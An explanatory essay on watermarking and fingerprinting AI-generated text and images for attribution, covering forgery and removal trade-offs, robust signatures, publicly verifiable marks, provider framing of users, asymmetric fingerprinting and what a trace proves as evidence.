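Suppose Alice has a chatbot write a 200-token notice that includes the sentence "The drug is safe for children", and posts it online. Bob copies the notice, inserts "not" before "safe", and spreads the result. If the chatbot's mark identifies users, a tracer will name Alice. The trace is correct in that the model wrote nearly all of the text for her, but she never published the false claim.

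With a green-list mark, the insertion adds one token and can change the colour of one other. If the original had 160 green tokens, its z-score was 8.5, and the altered version scores at least 8.3. No threshold could accept a harmless typo but reject this change, because the detector measures how much of the wording has survived, not whether the meaning has changed.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a mark that survives any ten substitutions in a 200-token text will be detected in about $2 \times 10^{66}$ versions of it. Nearly all are gibberish, but some of the readable ones contain claims that the original author would reject. *MetaSeal* (Zhou, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes the same trade-off for images, where making a mark survive more changes also means a detector will attribute more altered pictures to the original source.

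They argue that a mark for attribution should favour resistance to forgery over resistance to removal, because a forged mark may get an artist or AI company blamed for a picture they never made, while removing a mark prevents anyone from identifying the source. That priority is reasonable for anyone whose name is in the mark. A scammer's victims might prefer the opposite, since removing the mark helps the scammer avoid being identified.

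### Comparing a mark with a perfect record

Most proofs about false positives cover only text written independently of the key. Song and Shahabi find this too narrow, because people now read AI-generated text all the time. If someone reads a thousand marked answers and picks up their phrasing, that person's writing is no longer independent of the key, so the usual guarantee doesn't cover it.

Song and Shahabi start instead from an imaginary ledger that records every prompt and response. An *ideal attribution mechanism* is a fixed rule that uses the ledger to decide whether a text belongs to the provider. For example, the rule might accept any passage that differs from part of a recorded response in at most 5% of its bits. A watermark is *faithful* if its detector, which has a key but no ledger, almost always gives the same answer as the rule. This must hold even for texts that people choose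 after querying both the model and the detector. A false positive is a text that the detector accepts and the rule rejects, and a false negative is the reverse.

The rule can't accept everything in the ledger. A user could paste in a page of *The Hobbit* or a rival's essay and ask the model to repeat it, and the ledger would then contain that text as a response. Song and Shahabi therefore require that text fixed in advance almost never count as the provider's. A rule can meet this requirement by ignoring predictable output. Watermarks suit such a rule because a model copying a text has no choices in which to hide a mark. A search of a real log would also need to check the prompts.

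For ordinary language models, these marks are robust but not fully faithful. Suppose the underlying code tolerates errors in 20% of its bits, and typical prose produces errors in 12% before anyone edits it. The provider can then promise to recognise text in which users have changed up to 8% of the bits. But a very unpredictable response starts with almost no errors, so the detector may still accept it after someone has changed nearly 20%. Accepting it is a false positive under the 8% rule, though a fairly mild one, since most of the text still comes from the model.

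### Signatures that tolerate small changes

Song and Shahabi suggested in December 2025 that a new kind of digital signature might make marks both robust and hard to forge. Two months later, Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026) constructed such a signature in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*.

Lin and colleagues aim for weaker protection against forgery than an ordinary signature provides. They count a text as forged only if it is far from every response the attacker has received, so a text close to a real response may pass even if its meaning has changed. Some weakening is unavoidable, because a robust mark has to accept close texts.

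Earlier designs signed one block of text and hid the signature in the next block, so changing a single bit of the signed block made the check fail. The new scheme uses a property-preserving hash, which compresses a block but still allows a verifier to test whether two blocks are close. No efficient attacker can find blocks for which the test gives the wrong answer. The provider's software works as follows:

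1. Generate the first block of the response as usual.
2. Compute the block's hash and sign the hash with an ordinary digital signature. Together, the hash and the signature form the "robust signature".
3. Generate the next block and hide the robust signature in it, using an undetectable mark that tolerates some errors.
4. Continue in the same way, so that each block carries the robust signature of the block before it.

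To check a text, the verifier extracts the robust signature from each block and confirms that the provider signed the hash. It then uses the hash to test whether the preceding block is close to the original.

An attacker who wants a distant text to pass must either sign a new hash, which would require breaking the ordinary signature scheme, or reuse an old one, which would require finding a distant block that the hash wrongly treats as close. The guarantee therefore holds even against someone who has the verification key and has seen many marked responses.

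The scheme can also help when someone changes a text's meaning. In Lin and colleagues' version, the hash lets the verifier work out which bits have changed and recover the original block. If someone changes "The drug is now safe" to "The drug is not safe", the text still passes, but the verifier also gets the original sentence. A person can then decide who is responsible for the new meaning, even if the provider kept no log.

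The guarantees cover only substitutions, so an inserted "not" could shift the following bits and make the check fail. They also don't protect the final block from forgery, because no later block carries its signature.

The text must also be long. A common type of digital signature has 512 bits. The chat model Zephyr's output has about 1.1 bits of entropy per token, so hiding the signature in it takes at least 460 tokens. Verification needs two blocks of equal size, which brings the minimum to 920 tokens, and the hash and error correction would add considerably to that. Lin and colleagues prove their results mathematically and report no tests on a real language model.

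The theorem concerns a single key, but a provider could give each account its own signing key. Colluders who had never seen text from Alice's account then couldn't produce anything that passed verification under her key. If they had seen text she published, they could produce only close variants of it, except in the final block. They could still avoid being identified by switching accounts after every block, so that no signature followed the block it covered. Cohen and colleagues' scheme can trace text mixed this way because it checks each block separately.

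### Marks that anyone can check

An accused user, a newspaper or a court may not want to rely on the provider's own detector. But a green-list detector needs the same key that the provider uses to mark text, so anyone who can run it independently can also forge the mark. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) describes the general problem that letting others detect a mark gives them information that can help them remove or forge it. A mark that anyone can detect but only authorised parties can embed remains a goal for research.

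Digital signatures are a natural starting point because the key that verifies a signature can't create one. Lin and colleagues' framework has a public version for this reason, but the share of errors it tolerates shrinks towards zero as the blocks get longer, while the secret-key version tolerates a constant share.

A public mark must also survive edits by people who hold the detection key. Song and Shahabi called this an open problem. The code by Christ, Golowich and colleagues provides this protection for a very small share of edits, but resistance to removal does not by itself prevent forgery.

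Some designs avoid publishing a full detector. In a zero-knowledge protocol, the provider proves that a mark is present without revealing anything that would help someone remove it, but the person checking the mark still needs the provider's cooperation. *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (2026) describes detection keys that work only on outputs with certain attributes. A provider could, for example, give a school a key that detects only text from student accounts. Anyone who obtained a leaked key could not use it to detect marks on other outputs.

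*MetaSeal* signs information about an image's content, turns the signature into a pattern such as a QR code, and hides the pattern in the image. Anyone with the public key can verify the signature. If someone moves the pattern to an unrelated image, verification should fail because the signed information doesn't match the new content. Tampering also leaves visible damage in the pattern.

However, it is hard to define when two pictures are close enough to count as the same. Lin and colleagues discuss an earlier study of neural networks that summarise images, in which researchers easily constructed pictures that looked different but had nearly the same summary. A signature on one picture's summary could therefore be accepted for a different picture. Property-preserving hashes avoid this problem for simple measures of distance between pixels, but the available ones may be too slow to use.

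Zhu, Wang and Gao (2026), in *Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks*, vary the position and timing of the mark according to the picture's content, because a fixed pattern is easier to learn and copy. In their experiments, this method did better than existing marks against three known forgery attacks. But they assume the attacker doesn't know how the method works, an assumption cryptographers usually avoid.

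### Can the provider frame a user?

The provider holds every codeword, so it can generate a text with Alice's mark. A dishonest employee with access to the keys could do the same. Pfitzmann and Waidner explained in *Anonymous Fingerprinting* (1997) that an ordinary trace cannot convince a third party, because the merchant could have made the leaked copy itself.

A provider that uses a Tardos code can even frame someone without producing a new copy. Charpentier and colleagues showed that it can wait for a real leak and then lie about the secret biases it used to compute the scores. In their example, the code has 1,000 positions and each of three colluders scores about 212 points on average. If the colluders copied each bit from a randomly chosen member, an innocent user's bits match the leaked ones at three quarters of the positions. Those matches normally add little to the user's score because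 many are at positions where nearly everyone has the same bit. Replacing a true bias with a new random one removes the link between the bias and how common each bit value is, which adds about 1.08 points on average. Replacing about 200 biases therefore raises any chosen user to a colluder's usual score.

The false biases follow the correct distribution, so a judge who sees only these biases can't detect the fraud. Requiring the provider to commit to the biases before distributing any copies would prevent this fraud, but it wouldn't prevent the forgery of a complete copy.

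In 1996, Pfitzmann and Schunter proposed a stronger solution, *asymmetric fingerprinting*, in which only the buyer knows the complete marked copy. If that copy leaks, the merchant can extract a proof from it. Pfitzmann and Sadeghi (2000) compare the proof to a signed statement, "I redistributed", that only the buyer could have produced.

Charpentier and colleagues' version for Tardos codes works roughly like this:

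1. For each position, the provider prepares a set of encrypted slips, such as 30 with a 1 and 70 with a 0 for a bias of 30%. It puts them in a public directory that nobody can alter.
2. The buyer draws one slip for each position. The provider can't see which slip the buyer drew, and the buyer can't see the others.
3. The buyer reveals about half of the resulting bits to the provider, without knowing which half.
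4. The provider embeds all the bits in encrypted form, so it never sees the other half.
5. After a leak, the provider uses the half it knows to draw up a list of suspects. A judge then obtains the true biases from the directory and the suspects' keys, and computes the full scores.

The provider can't reliably frame a buyer because it doesn't know half of the buyer's codeword. The judge can also ignore the half the provider knows. The protocol roughly doubles the code's length and requires a judge whom both sides trust.

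The accused buyer also has to take part in the trial and still have the necessary secrets. Pfitzmann and Waidner note that a buyer might have forgotten a password or died. They constructed schemes that don't need the buyer at the trial, but considered them too complex to be more than a proof that such schemes exist.

The amount of data that had to be sent was another obstacle. *Communication Optimal Tardos-based Asymmetric Fingerprinting* (Kiayias, Leonardos and colleagues, 2015) presented the first scheme in which the total transmission is only slightly larger than the file, provided the file is large enough.

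Nobody appears to have published an asymmetric scheme for AI outputs. Pictures and recordings seem easier, because the provider could generate one and then mark it as it would a film. Text is harder because the model needs the words already generated to produce the next one, so a provider that runs the model normally sees the finished text, including the mark. Hiding the text from the provider would require either running the model on encrypted data, which takes far more computation than ordinary generation, or choosing the words on the user's own device, where the user could leave out the mark.

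### What a trace is worth as evidence

If the provider is honest and its keys are secret, a good trace shows that a text contains material the model generated for a particular account. It doesn't show who was using the account, who published the text, or whether the published version keeps the original meaning.

Tracing AI text also reveals less about wrongdoing than tracing a leaked film. A reviewer who receives a screener isn't allowed to pass it on, so tracing a leaked copy to that reviewer is evidence of wrongdoing. People who use chatbots publish the results all the time, usually with permission. Any offence has to lie in what the text says or how someone used it, and the trace provides no evidence about either.

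Better codes can't rule out that a traced copy or account was stolen. Suppose hijacked accounts produce 2% of the fraudulent messages that a provider traces. Even if the tracer never makes a technical error, one trace in 50 will lead to the victim of a theft. Pfitzmann and Waidner similarly argue that even with a cryptographic proof, a court would have to ask whether someone stole the copy from an honest buyer.

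An investigator would therefore want several other records:

- login and device records, to show who was using the account when the model generated the text;
- the original output, from a log or a recoverable mark, to reveal any later changes;
- the exact text that the provider tested, where it came from, and how many other texts and accounts the provider checked;
- a commitment to the codewords and biases that predates the leak, so that an independent expert can repeat the calculation.

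The commitment can show whether the provider changed its records afterwards, but not whether the provider secretly generated the text itself. If the provider is a party to the dispute, the case needs evidence from outside the company, such as messages on the suspect's phone or payments to the suspect's bank account.

How strong the evidence must be also depends on what happens to the accused. A provider might reasonably suspend an account because of a strong trace if the owner can appeal and recover it. A criminal conviction is much harder to undo, and Pfitzmann and Waidner call a wrongful finding of guilt "a fate much worse than losing some revenue".
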